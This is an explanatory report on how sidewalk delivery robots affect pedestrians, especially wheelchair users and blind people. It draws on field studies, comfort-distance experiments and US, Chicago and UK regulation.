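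In San José, California, graduate students followed small robots made by Kiwibot for 12 hours in the fall of 2021, nine of them downtown and three at a shopping mall. Alexander (2022) reports in *Robots Among Us* that the robots often stopped and started for no obvious reason, and that people walked around the robots far more often than the robots went around people. Of the close calls and incidents the students recorded, 43% were close calls with people, but no robot hit anyone. Robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times in nine hours, and bystanders rescued them every time, on average once every 45 minutes. Workers on an active construction site carried out one of these rescues.

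The San José study probably understates the problems a large fleet would cause. The downtown sidewalks were wide and uncrowded, and the robots there followed a fixed route. The city supplied the observation forms, and Kiwibot helped with logistics. Other US pilots had similar limits. In *Pedestrian delivery robots have a lot of the same challenges as pedestrians* (2022), the researcher Larco told Streetsblog USA that those pilots had produced more curiosity than real difficulty between robots and pedestrians. But the routes had very few people on foot, and Larco acknowledged that a denser city might be different.

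Online videos have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to film a robot doing something odd. Yu and colleagues also searched TikTok for delivery robots together with the word "lost" or "why", which favors robots in trouble. From 612 results they kept 117 videos, all in English or without speech. They counted 20 cases of people changing their path for a robot and eight of people stopping for one. Three pedestrians stepped off the sidewalk onto a driveway or a lawn. An older woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way around. Six people deliberately stepped in front of a robot to test it.

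These videos can't be used to estimate how often robots make people leave the sidewalk, because uneventful encounters rarely get posted. They are better evidence of the kinds of conflict that occur, including ones a fixed camera might miss. For example, three friends had to stop chatting and scatter as a robot approached. Yu and colleagues also analyzed 2,067 comments, and about two-thirds of those on whether robots belonged in cities were positive, but the commenters were responding to videos and didn't have to get out of a robot's way.

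### Comfortable, but still stepping aside

Gehrke and colleagues also surveyed 522 people in the university's student unions in April 2022. As pedestrians, 61% were comfortable or very comfortable sharing paths with the robots, and 12% were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable. Yet 71% had changed their path because of a robot. Of those, 57% were comfortable, compared with 73% of the others, so most people evidently don't find an occasional detour upsetting.

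Cyclists were more doubtful. Of the 268 people who rated their comfort on a bicycle, 32% were uncomfortable and 28% comfortable. All respondents also watched short videos, filmed from the point of view of a pedestrian or cyclist swerving to avoid an oncoming robot. People who had changed their path before were less comfortable with the one-second swerves. People who ordered from the robots at least twice a month were more comfortable with the pedestrian's one-second swerve.

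These results are weak evidence about bystanders in general. About three-quarters of the respondents had used the delivery service, 96% were between 18 and 24, and the researchers recruited them in the buildings the robots set out from. In San José, more than 80% of 82 people surveyed felt safe or very safe around delivery robots, but many had never seen one in person. Neither survey can show how older people feel about meeting a robot every day.

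### The people who can't just step around

A detour that takes a student one step may be impossible for someone with a mobility disability. Researchers held video interviews with 15 people who have such disabilities, 12 of whom used wheelchairs. They showed each person a film of a delivery robot and pictures of several models, then asked about sidewalk width, slopes, crowds and weather.

All 15 participants were worried about competing with robots for space. Ten said that if a robot didn't make way, they might have to do things like back up, leave the sidewalk, cross grass or change their route. But a wheelchair can sink into wet grass, and someone who drops off a curb may not be able to get back onto the sidewalk. All 15 also considered curb cuts irreplaceable. Wheelchair users and robots both need them, since neither can step off the curb anywhere as people on foot can.

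Fourteen of the 15 reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk. Two said they would hesitate even though there was room, because they couldn't judge the gap or predict what the robots would do. Three pointed out that a robot might stop exactly where they were heading. Going around it in a manual wheelchair takes physical effort, time and precise steering.

The interviewees were reacting mainly to pictures, so the interviews show what they expect more than what has happened to them. Their average age was 32.5, so the group also leaves out most older wheelchair users. But 80% were interested in using delivery robots themselves, so their worries don't come from a general dislike of the technology. The researchers also spoke to eight robotics practitioners, four of them in industry. Several of those four said that companies short of money and time tend to neglect accessibility,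 and one said that it becomes a priority only after something goes wrong.

Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues (2021), in *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk*, provide more evidence of actual encounters, though mostly with rental bikes and scooters. They interviewed 24 people, including disabled residents, activists, city officials and company staff, mainly about Seattle and Pittsburgh. Co-author Emily Ackerman is the wheelchair user whom a Starship robot kept from a curb ramp in Pittsburgh, so the paper adds detail to her account but can't independently corroborate it.

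In Seattle, at about 11 p.m., a wheelchair user identified as Lydia found a rental bike on the ramp she needed. To reach another ramp, she had to go through a part of the road where cars had a green light. Mary, a blind activist, kept finding bikes at bus stops, in crosswalks and on curb ramps, and said that people had broken their white canes on them. On one group walk, a blind man went ahead to throw the bikes onto the grass before the others reached them. A robot can drive itself away, but it can also turn up where the sidewalk was clear a minute earlier, so learning where the obstacles are helps less than it does with bikes.

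The burden can continue after the encounter, in ways that a count of near misses doesn't include. Ackerman received so much online abuse for speaking up that she felt unsafe on her campus. Lydia learned only by chance that she could ask her employer's campus police to remove a bike, and said she wouldn't want to wait half an hour or more to get into a building.

There is less evidence about other groups. MacGregor and Young warn that robots could trip blind people, damage their canes or confuse their guide dogs. The standoff Haben Girma described, involving her own dog, supports the concern about guide dogs. MacGregor and Young also cite crash tests in which a 60 kg robot at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children, whose heads and torsos are low enough for the robot to hit directly. Serve's newest model can go faster than that, though it may not do so near people. Children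 also seek the robots out, and Yu and colleagues saw three children chasing a robot for fun.

There are individual cases of conflicts involving older people, such as Perez, who was 73, but no rate for older people as a group. Gehrke and colleagues sorted people by how they traveled, not by age or disability. The case that disabled people bear more of the burden therefore depends on their testimony and on the physical facts of ramps, widths and turning. Those are strong grounds for believing that each conflict is harder on them, but nobody has measured how many more conflicts they have.

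### Can the robots' data make up for it?

Operators have started to argue that their robots can make sidewalks easier to use. In April 2026, Coco agreed to share its data on sidewalk hazards with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people that has about 90,000 downloads. When a robot comes across an obstacle, Coco's system adds it to a map for a set period, perhaps six hours for a toppled scooter or a week for construction. The app then warns users aloud about 10 m before they reach the obstacle (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). Users can report that an obstacle has gone, which also improves Coco's routes.

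Coco says its maps have also helped wheelchair users. In the Abbot Kinney area of Venice, Los Angeles, the company identified three places where new curb cuts would connect the whole neighborhood, and its chief executive says the city has installed them. If so, the curb cuts will have a lasting benefit for people who never order from Coco, and also for Coco, whose robots need them too.

However, a warning about a scooter doesn't make up for a robot blocking the ramp. Gioino describes hazards such as scooters, construction and bad curbs, but doesn't mention alerts about Coco's own robots, which a blind pedestrian might want most. The article appeared on the day Coco announced the partnership, so it couldn't show whether the alerts reduced falls or detours. Coco could test this by comparing how often app users run into obstacles with and without the alerts.

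### Who keeps count

Several public registers collect robot incidents, but they depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event, which makes it useful for following a case over time. The Machine Record covers only commercial robots, links each case to its sources, and lets companies add an unedited response to any case that names them. Its entry on the Tallinn bus crash lists four sources, all press reports, and states that no regulator or court document backs the case yet. Later articles often repeat the first, so these may not be four independent accounts.

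The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarize and classify news, and the results can be contradictory. In its entry *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, the summary lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. The explanation below it refers to humanoid robots and states that the article describes no actual harm. It classes the event as a hazard, the monitor's term for something that could plausibly lead to harm, so anyone counting injuries by category would miss this one.

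Complaint lines can record incidents too minor for the news. Bennett and colleagues found that companies' own reporting channels for bikes and scooters worked so badly that some cities took complaints through 311, the number for non-emergency city services. A Los Angeles official told them that this gave the city a record it could use to hold companies to their response times. Chicago has a 311 category for delivery robots, and residents there have also gathered reports through a petition. These reports can reveal blocked ramps and forced detours, but not how often they happen. People complain to 311 only if they know about it and have the time, and a petition mainly attracts people who already object to the robots. Complaints could also rise because the robots are behaving worse, because there are more of them, or because they are getting more publicity.

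A legal duty to report would be more reliable. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required makers and operators of automated road vehicles to report certain crashes. This requirement applies to motor vehicles, which federal law defines as those manufactured primarily for use on public streets, roads and highways. It therefore appears not to cover a robot built mainly for sidewalks, even if the robot hits someone while crossing a road. It is less clear whether it covers Coco's new model, which can also use streets and bike lanes, because that depends on which use counts as primary.

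## How close may a robot come before people mind?

Even a complete register of crashes would not include a robot passing close enough to make someone flinch. Researchers have mostly studied this discomfort by measuring how far people stay from a robot, or how far away they want it to stay. Many started from the distance zones around people that the American anthropologist Edward Hall described in the 1960s.

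### Hall's zones

Hall coined the word proxemics for the study of how people use the space between them. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), he describes talking to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still. Whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, within a range from a whisper to a shout, they measured the distance. This gave eight distances, but after watching people in social situations, Hall decided that four were enough.

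Intimate distance extends to 18 inches (0.45 m) and is for comforting, wrestling or whispering. Personal distance extends to 4 feet (1.2 m), the farthest apart two people can be and still touch fingers if both stretch out an arm. Social distance extends to about 12 feet (3.6 m) and suits acquaintances and business. Anything farther is public distance.

Hall warned that these figures were "only a first approximation" and did not represent even Americans in general. He had observed and interviewed healthy, middle-class adults, mainly from the northeastern United States, many of them in business or the professions. The distances also shrink in noise, in dim light and when people are angry. Passengers on a packed subway put up with touching strangers by keeping still, tensing their muscles and looking into the distance.

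Jafari, Nguyen and Liu point out in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) that many robot studies still use Hall's distances. There is good reason to doubt that these zones fit a robot passing a stranger, because their boundaries are based on what people sense of each other. At intimate distance, people feel each other's warmth and breath, and the other person's face is too close to see properly. A knee-high delivery robot doesn't breathe and has no face at eye level, but its wheels could run over someone's foot.

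Two people in conversation settle on a distance together and keep it for minutes, whereas a passing robot is close for a second or so and the pedestrian has to guess where it will be next. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that people on foot scan about 4.5 m ahead for possible collisions and try to stay 80 cm from anyone they pass.

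### Standing in front of a robot

The early experiments mostly copied Hall's situation, with a robot in place of one of the people. For *The Influence of Subjects’ Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones* (2005), Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues furnished a university conference room in England as a living room and invited 28 staff members and students. Two hidden operators steered the robot, which was 1.1 m tall and looked like a machine. Each person walked toward it as far as felt comfortable. Then the robot drove toward them at about 1 m/s until they said "Stop".

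When participants walked up to the robot, about 60% stopped within Hall's personal or social range. The other 40% came within 0.45 m, a distance at which a stranger would normally make people uneasy. When the robot approached them, 38% let it come to 0.5 m, where its safety system stopped it. Walters and colleagues concluded that this large minority probably didn't treat the robot as a social being at all.

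Because the robot halted at 0.5 m, nobody knows how much closer those people would have let it come. The researchers also estimated distances from video to the nearest 0.25 m, so they could easily have put some people on the wrong side of the 0.45 m line. But people differed by more than measurement error can explain. Some were content almost touching the robot, and others stopped more than a meter away.

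Later studies looked for traits that would explain the spread. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) tested 30 people and found that those with experience of robots or pets let robots come closer. Turning the robot's head toward a person's face made women want more distance and men less. In a study of 33 people, Syrdal, Koay and colleagues also found that men and women preferred different directions of approach, and that personality mattered.

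These patterns have not been consistent across studies. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* puts the usual distance from a small humanoid robot at 0.5 to 1 m, a little less than the 1 m or so that people keep from a stranger when asking for directions. It also notes that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, found no consistent effect of age, gender or familiarity. Each experiment had about 30 people, so some of the reported differences are probably due to chance.

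### Walking past one

Bystanders on a sidewalk rarely walk up to a robot to talk to it, so experiments on passing are more relevant. *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, 2006) describes an early one, in which a robot drove toward ten people at 0.6 m/s in a 2.5 m wide corridor in Stockholm. The robot began to move aside when it was 6 m away and aimed to pass at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 m. People were most comfortable with the widest pass, rating their comfort at 4.25 out of 5 on average.

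The experiment could show only that people preferred the widest of three close passes, because all three distances lie inside people's intimate zone. Pacchierotti and colleagues nevertheless took the result as support for the idea that people want robots to stay out of that zone. The participants' comments suggest that a robot's sideways movement also matters to people as a sign that it has detected them, apart from the room it gives them. At the smaller distances, some felt that the robot was going its own way and hadn't noticed them. At 0.4 m, some found the maneuver larger than necessary, and one man said that the robot was paying too much attention to him.

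The distance at which a robot moves aside also matters. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people imagined using a delivery service in a residential building. They preferred the robot to drive down the middle of the corridor and then move to the side, rather than stop or keep to the side throughout. Moving aside at 6 m felt uncomfortably close, and moving at 10 m confused some of them, presumably because they couldn't tell that the robot was reacting to them. The designers chose 8 m.

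Neggers and colleagues ran the most systematic passing experiments. In the first, 32 people in Eindhoven walked down a corridor while a humanoid robot passed them at 0.35 m/s, at nine distances from 50 to 130 cm. Average comfort on a seven-point scale rose from 4.1 at 50 cm to 6.7 at 110 cm. From 90 cm upward, another 10 cm made no clear difference. The researchers described the relationship with a curve called an inverted Gaussian:

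C(d) = 1 + a₀ × (1 − e^(−d²/2σ²))

Here C is comfort, d is the passing distance, a₀ is how far comfort can rise above the bottom of the scale, and σ sets how much distance that rise takes. In trials where the robot came closer each time, a₀ was 5.7 and σ was 44 cm. On that curve, moving the robot from 50 to 60 cm away adds about 0.7 points of comfort, while moving it from 110 to 120 cm adds only 0.1.

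The curve has no step that would set a natural limit, and Neggers and colleagues say that any cut-off is arbitrary. If they required an average comfort of 6 out of 7, the robot would have to pass at least 80 cm away. They measured from the center of the robot to the center of the person, so the gap between the two would be only about 36 cm. People therefore gave a high rating to a robot that passed well inside Hall's intimate zone, at least when it was moving at a quarter of a delivery robot's usual speed.

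Their second experiment also varied the robot's speed. Twenty-one people walked past an industrial robot, 48 cm wide and 1.21 m tall, that traveled at up to 1.7 m/s (6 km/h), about as fast as a Starship robot. Comfort fell as speed rose, except that at distances above 80 cm people preferred a robot moving at 0.8 m/s to one moving at 0.35 m/s. They may have been irritated at having to wait for the slower robot to finish, which would be an effect of the experiment, or they may have found its slowness puzzling. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a 2024 review, also reports discomfort when robots pass too slowly or too fast.

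The participants' movements largely matched their ratings. When the planned distance was 60 cm, people drifted away from the robot and widened the gap by about 12 cm. In a real encounter, bystanders may therefore create part of a comfortable distance themselves.

### Distance, speed and time

Jafari and colleagues studied which features of an encounter are associated with comfort. They recruited 32 volunteers at a university in Taiwan, 22 men and 10 women aged 23 to 41. Each walked five times down a 3.2 m wide hallway toward a small wheeled robot and rated the encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). The robot moved at 1.4 m/s (5 km/h) for half the volunteers and at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) for the others. A person steered it by remote control, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself.

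One of the features was projected time to collision, which is the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. If they are 4 m apart and closing at 2.7 m/s, it is about 1.5 seconds. Unlike ordinary time to collision, it has a value even when the two will miss each other. It falls as they approach and rises again just before they draw level, when the distance stops shrinking.

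When two parties pass on straight, parallel lines, the lowest value in the encounter equals twice the sideways distance divided by their closing speed. Suppose a person walks at 1.3 m/s and a robot passes 1 m to the side. The lowest value is 0.74 seconds if the robot moves at 1.4 m/s and 0.49 seconds if it moves at 2.8 m/s. Doubling the closing speed halves the lowest value, as does halving the distance.

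Comfort was slightly more closely related to this lowest time than to any other measure. The correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.22 for minimum distance and 0.21 for speed. The sideways distance at the moment of passing and the sharpness of the robot's turns had no statistically significant relationship with comfort. Average comfort was 4.0 at the lower speed and 3.6 at the higher one, but only 16 people experienced each speed, so part of that difference could come from who happened to be in each group.

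The researchers then built a predictor that adds up points for all six features and flags an encounter as comfortable if the total reaches 4. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as comfortable. Of the 82 encounters it flagged, 64 were comfortable and 18 were not, which gives odds of about 3.6 to 1. Of the 63 it didn't flag, 31 were comfortable and 32 were not, which gives odds of about 1 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds ratio of 3.67.

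Of the people flagged, 78% were comfortable, compared with 49% of those not flagged, so a flagged person is about 1.6 times as likely to be comfortable, not nearly four times as the figure of 3.67 might suggest. The paper's abstract describes 3.67 as the odds of being comfortable rather than uncomfortable once flagged, which is a different quantity that happens to have a similar value.

The predictor is also less useful than the ratio makes it seem. It classified 96 of the 145 encounters correctly, but guessing "comfortable" every time would have got 95 right. It did detect 32 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters, all of which that guess would have missed, but it classified the other 18 as comfortable, which is the worse kind of error for a bystander. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it on the same encounters they had used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new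 people.

Their second paper, *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (July 2026), adds robots that drove themselves. These used one of two versions of a social force model, which steers a robot as if people and walls were pushing it away. The push depends on distance in the standard version and on projected time to collision in the new one. The time-based robot stayed farther from people on average (0.99 m against 0.73 m), slowed down more near them and got a median comfort rating of 4, against 3 for the standard one.

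People were more comfortable with the remote-controlled robot at 1.4 m/s than with the time-based robot, even though it passed at about the same distance and left them less time. They also rated its movement as smoother, with a median of 5 against 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that comfort depends on time, distance and smoothness together. The evidence for smoothness is the weakest of the three, because people rated comfort and smoothness on the same form straight after each encounter, and someone who liked the encounter overall may have marked both highly.

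The researchers also kept the remote-controlled robots at a constant speed, because operators in pilot tests had often slowed down near people, which would have made the comparison with the self-driving robots harder to interpret. A constant speed is easy to predict, and that may be what people meant by "smooth". If so, repeatedly adjusting a robot's speed to make people more comfortable could undo some of the benefit.

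The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because they almost certainly describe the same volunteers. The number of volunteers, their ages and their answers about trust in robots are identical in both.

### What else changes the answer

People's comfort depends a great deal on the direction a robot comes from. Neggers and colleagues found an average comfort of 5.5 when the robot came toward people and 4.6 when it overtook them. Part of that gap is due to speed, because the robot overtook people only at the two higher speeds, but overtaking also scored lower when compared at those speeds alone. An earlier study by the same group, *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, found that people were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than in front, especially if it was humanoid. This is probably because people can see where an oncoming robot is going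 but must rely on their hearing for one that comes from behind.

Overtaking can also take much longer than passing head-on. A robot traveling at 6 km/h is only 1 km/h faster than someone walking at 5 km/h, so it needs about seven seconds to get from 1 m behind them to 1 m ahead. If the two were moving toward each other at those speeds, they would cover the same 2 m in well under a second.

A robot's sound could help bystanders or annoy them. Jafari and colleagues list noise, size and shape among the things that affect how pleasant an encounter is, but they used only one robot and so couldn't measure their effects. People probably welcome a quiet motor when they can see the robot. But the sound may be the only warning for someone who is blind or is approached from behind, and traffic can drown it out.

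The evidence on size is indirect. In Eindhoven, the same type of curve fitted the humanoid and the industrial robot, though with different values. The robot in Taiwan weighed 25 kg, about as much as a Starship robot, so its results are the easiest to apply to small delivery robots. Applying them to a 250 kg machine would be unwise, because people have better reason to avoid it. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2025 study of delivery robots by Song and colleagues, in which people watching videos felt less comfortable as the robot's speed increased. The viewers were in no danger of being hit, so the study shows how people expect to feel near a robot.

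Evidence on whether people get used to robots is mixed. In Stockholm, participants were more comfortable with all three distances the second time, and some who were frightened at first said they hadn't known what to expect. In Taiwan, average comfort was 3.8 on both the first and fifth encounters, perhaps because 20 of the 32 volunteers there were already familiar with mobile robots. Each experiment lasted a single session, so neither can show whether someone who meets ten robots a day on the way to work becomes indifferent to them or fed up.

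Culture affects the distances people keep from each other. Hall noted that Americans reacted with outrage when strangers touched them in public, while people from the Middle East did not. In a comparison of countries published in 2017, the preferred distance from a stranger ranged from under 90 cm in Argentina and Bulgaria to over 120 cm in Romania and Saudi Arabia. Preferred distances from robots plausibly vary in a similar way. The experiments in England, Sweden, the Netherlands and Taiwan can't settle whether they do, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as how fast the robot moved.

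The same distance between centers leaves a wheelchair user a smaller gap than a walker, because a wheelchair is wider. Eindhoven walkers rated 80 cm between centers 6 out of 7. At that distance, a robot 0.6 m wide leaves a gap of 25 cm beside a walker 0.5 m wide, but only 15 cm beside a wheelchair user 0.7 m wide, whose hand is on the wheel rim on that side. Most wheelchairs also can't move sideways to widen the gap. Someone who uses a white cane sweeps it across the path ahead, so a robot can be in the way of the cane while it is still some distance from the person's body.

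### Who took part

These experiments probably make robots look more acceptable than they are, because the participants differ from bystanders on an ordinary sidewalk. Most were students or university staff who had volunteered to meet a robot, which people who dislike robots have little reason to do. In Taiwan, participants rated their trust in mobile robots at an average of 3.8 out of 5 before they started, which Jafari and colleagues consider higher than in the general population.

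The samples also have gaps in age and disability. The first Eindhoven experiment included someone aged 81, but the average age was 32, and nobody in the second was over 35. The walking experiments had no children, and the Stockholm, Eindhoven and Taiwan papers mention no participants who used a wheelchair or a cane. Hall's original sample included only healthy adults. The comfort curves therefore leave out the people who would be harmed most if a robot misjudged a pass.

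*Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2026) reviewed 39 experiments published from 2020 to 2025, of which 30 took place in laboratories and only two outdoors. In 23 of them, the researchers varied only one factor, such as the direction of approach, so they couldn't learn, for example, whether a robot coming from behind should keep a greater distance when it moves faster. Some of the studies found that people want more space in front of them than behind, while others found the opposite.

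Every volunteer also knew that a robot was coming, whereas a bystander may be looking at a phone, carrying shopping or holding a child's hand. In *A Visual Method for Robot Proxemics Measurements*, Van Oosterhout and Visser instead recorded how far festival visitors stood from a robot, without telling them about the experiment. This avoids the problem with volunteers but raises the central problem of this subject, which is that the visitors hadn't agreed to take part.

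### Can one distance serve as a specification?

A city or manufacturer might want a single minimum distance, such as 1 m. The Taiwanese data allow a rough test of that rule. People were comfortable in 76% of the 62 encounters where the robot stayed at least 1 m away, and in 58% of the 83 where it came closer. The rule would have forbidden 48 encounters that people didn't mind and allowed 15 that they did mind.

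A minimum distance also means little unless it is clear how to measure it. Neggers and colleagues measured from center to center, while Pacchierotti and colleagues measured from the robot's side to where its sensors had located the person. A minimum of 0.8 m would be lenient if measured from center to center, but much stricter if measured as the gap between the robot and the nearest part of a person, a wheelchair or a cane.

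Sidewalk width further limits the distance a robot can keep. To pass a walker with a gap of 1.2 m, and so stay outside Hall's personal zone, a robot 0.6 m wide would need a sidewalk at least 2.5 m wide, allowing 0.1 m at each edge. On a sidewalk 1.8 m wide, the gap is only 0.5 m, whether the robot keeps moving or stops.

The robot can change only its speed there. With half a meter between them, the centers of robot and walker are 1.05 m apart. If the walker moves at 5 km/h, the lowest projected time to collision is about 0.3 seconds for a robot at 18 km/h, 0.7 seconds at 6 km/h and 1.5 seconds if the robot has stopped. Nobody has established which of these values is acceptable. Jafari and colleagues tested 0.7 seconds as a threshold between comfortable and uncomfortable encounters, but it separated them so weakly that the result could be chance.

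A single distance can still be useful as a minimum. Comfort dropped sharply at around 0.5 m in the Taiwanese trials, and 50 cm between centers was the least comfortable distance in the first Eindhoven experiment. This gives some basis for keeping a moving robot at least half a meter from pedestrians wherever there is room. Above that minimum, the evidence favors lowering the speed limit as the gap narrows, and setting it lower still for overtaking. The experiments provide no figures for children, frail older people or anyone using a wheelchair or a cane. Until someone has measured what they need, the cautious choice is to give them more room and pass them more slowly.

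## Who decides what robots may do on a sidewalk?

Lawmakers decide whether a robot may use the sidewalk, while engineers choose how much room it gives people. More than 20 US states allow personal delivery devices, according to *Personal Delivery Devices Now Permitted in Pedestrian Areas and Roadways*, a notice to residents from Yeadon Borough, Pennsylvania. Most of these laws treat the robot as a kind of pedestrian that must yield to human ones. Chicago allows the robots under a temporary pilot program. Britain has no specific law, although companies already run robots there.

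### What state laws require

Pennsylvania's Act 106 took effect on January 30, 2021. It classes delivery robots as pedestrians and gives them the same rights, with three exceptions listed on the state transportation department's page *Personal Delivery Devices*. The most important for bystanders is that robots must yield to all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas. Operators also need the department's authorization.

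Pennsylvania's law sets loose limits on delivery robots. A robot may weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo, and it needs no registration because it isn't legally a vehicle, according to PennDOT's *Bulletin 21-02 Act 106 Personal Delivery Devices* (2021). It may be 32 inches (81 cm) wide and 72 inches (183 cm) tall, according to Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Statutes*. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* gives the sidewalk speed limit as 12 mph (19 km/h). A robot at the weight and speed limits would have about 40 times the kinetic energy of a 45 kg robot at 7 km/h, the usual maximum weight and speed for sidewalk robots according to Policy Options. Pedestrian and accessibility advocates opposed the law, as did labor unions such as the Teamsters.

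Other states are stricter in some respects. Washington's weight limit is 120 pounds (54 kg), according to the same article. Policy Options gives the speed limit in Idaho and Florida as 16 km/h (10 mph), but Pittsburgh City Paper reports that Florida's limit is higher than Pennsylvania's.

Florida's statute on the devices, section 316.2071, also requires each robot to carry a plate or marker with its own number and the operator's name and contact details. The plate would help a bystander whose only record of a collision is a photograph of the robot driving away. The operator must have at least $100,000 of liability insurance for all its robots combined, which could easily fall short, since treating one serious spinal injury can cost more.

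State law can also restrict what cities may forbid. Florida allows the robots on sidewalks across the state and lets counties and cities regulate their safe operation. A Florida city can therefore set conditions, but a complete ban would probably conflict with state law. Toronto's council had the power to ban the robots, and it banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes in December 2021, after its accessibility advisory committee raised safety concerns.

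### What "yield" leaves open

Pennsylvania's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires operators to "yield the right-of-way, or safely navigate around," pedestrians and cyclists. PennDOT's summary leaves out the option to navigate around them, which matters a great deal on a narrow path.

On a road, a vehicle usually yields by waiting outside the other party's path, for example behind a line at a junction. A robot that stops in front of someone on a sidewalk lets them go first, but it is still in their way.

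Suppose a robot of the maximum legal width meets a wheelchair user on a sidewalk 1.8 m wide. If the wheelchair is 0.7 m wide and each of them stays 0.1 m from the edge, the gap between them is 9 cm. An operator could argue that a robot that crept past without touching her had safely navigated around her. On a path 1.2 m wide, the robot leaves at most 39 cm, so the wheelchair can't pass. The robot can usefully yield only by backing up to a driveway or a wider stretch, which may be some way behind it. While reversing, it can hit anyone following it. The clause doesn't specify how far the robot should back up or how early it should start.

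A strict rule that robots must yield to pedestrians conflicts with ordinary manners. When scaffolding narrows a sidewalk to a single lane, people usually let whoever is already inside come out first. A robot that is halfway through when a pedestrian arrives would have to reverse to follow the rule, even if continuing would clear the way sooner.

LegiScan's *Pennsylvania 2019 SB1199 Amended*, an earlier draft of the bill, would have required robots to "yield or clear the right-of-way" and to avoid unreasonably interfering with pedestrians. That wording fits the case of the robot that kept Emily Ackerman off a curb ramp in Pittsburgh. Its operator could have said it was yielding because it was standing still, but it was plainly in her way. The enacted clause on yielding uses neither phrase. Florida's statute does forbid unreasonable interference. A judge could apply that standard to a blocked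 ramp afterwards, but a robot's planner must be given a distance or a time in advance.

Pennsylvania's definition of "pedestrian" now includes delivery robots, so on a literal reading two robots that meet must each yield to the other. Pedestrian status favors robots at crosswalks, where drivers generally have to give way to pedestrians. This can put the burden of avoiding a crash on drivers, and on passengers like those who fell in the Tallinn bus.

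### Chicago's trial

Chicago's City Council approved its pilot in 2022, but Coco's first robots didn't appear until late 2024, in two wards. Serve launched 50 across much of the North and West Sides in September 2025. By May 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city, according to GRASP Lab. They operate under "emerging business" permits, and the city's transportation and consumer protection departments run the program jointly.

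The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, so the robots must leave if the council can't agree. In Pennsylvania, they can stay until the legislature changes the law. An end date gives the companies a reason to behave well and to produce evidence before the vote.

Josh Robertson, a Lincoln Park resident, started a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robot program until the city holds a public hearing. In WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026), he recalled that the first robot his family encountered "felt futuristic", but that the amusement wore off the first time they had to step out of a robot's way. More than 3,400 people from over 50 ZIP codes have signed the petition.

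Government Technology reports that Alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed residents of the 1st Ward and said they overwhelmingly opposed bringing more robots there. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true majority may be smaller. La Spata also asked what the city and its residents gain, and doubted that anyone had accurately accounted for the benefits and harms. Mayor Brandon Johnson told critics that the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what works and what needs to improve.

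The official record is limited. The city added its 311 category for robots in December 2025, about a year after Coco's first robots arrived, so it can't compare complaints from before and after their arrival. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk travel. If a handful means five, that is about one for every 6,000 miles. But the incidents reported to the city include a robot recovered from a canal and three that someone had flipped over, so the total counts harm to robots as well as harm to people.

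### Britain's gap in the law

The Highways Act 1835 bars "carriages" from pavements (sidewalks), and nobody has settled whether a delivery robot is a carriage. Lisa Johnson, a vice-president at the robot company Starship, believes the act is holding the company back in England. *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) describes her long campaign to persuade ministers. Starship's robots already run in several English towns and cities despite the legal uncertainty.

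The government's statements about delivery robots are hard to reconcile with some of what has happened locally. In May 2026 the transport minister Simon Lightwood said the government had not approved any of these operations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026). In July he said that where robots operate, they do so in partnership with the local authority. But in Sheffield, Starship set up a robot hub at a scout hut without telling residents or the council's transport and planning officers, according to *Delivery robots on UK pavements, the legal framework* (2026), an open letter from the pedestrian charity Living Streets. The council's electoral manager found the hub by accident while checking access to the building for its use as a polling station, and the council then opened a planning investigation.

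The government now plans to legalize trials. In September the chancellor, John Healey, announced powers that would let businesses test new technologies, including pavement robots. Local leaders would decide whether to hold a trial and how it should work. Lightwood has promised detailed public consultation before any permanent rules, and said a key part of the trial would be understanding the effect on pedestrians, especially the most vulnerable.

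In October 2026, the charity Living Streets called for an outright ban on delivery robots, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). "Our pavements are not for sale, they should be for people only," a spokesperson said. The charity cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people in the UK said the robots should not be on pavements. Four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and people with impaired mobility.

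The poll is weaker evidence than it looks. Living Streets didn't give the poll's dates or sample size, and its campaign page *My pavements are not for sale* puts the share opposed at half instead of 60%. The two figures may come from different surveys. The question about blind people is also easy to agree with, since someone who supports the robots could still agree that they "could" cause problems. Even so, either figure would mean that opposition is common.

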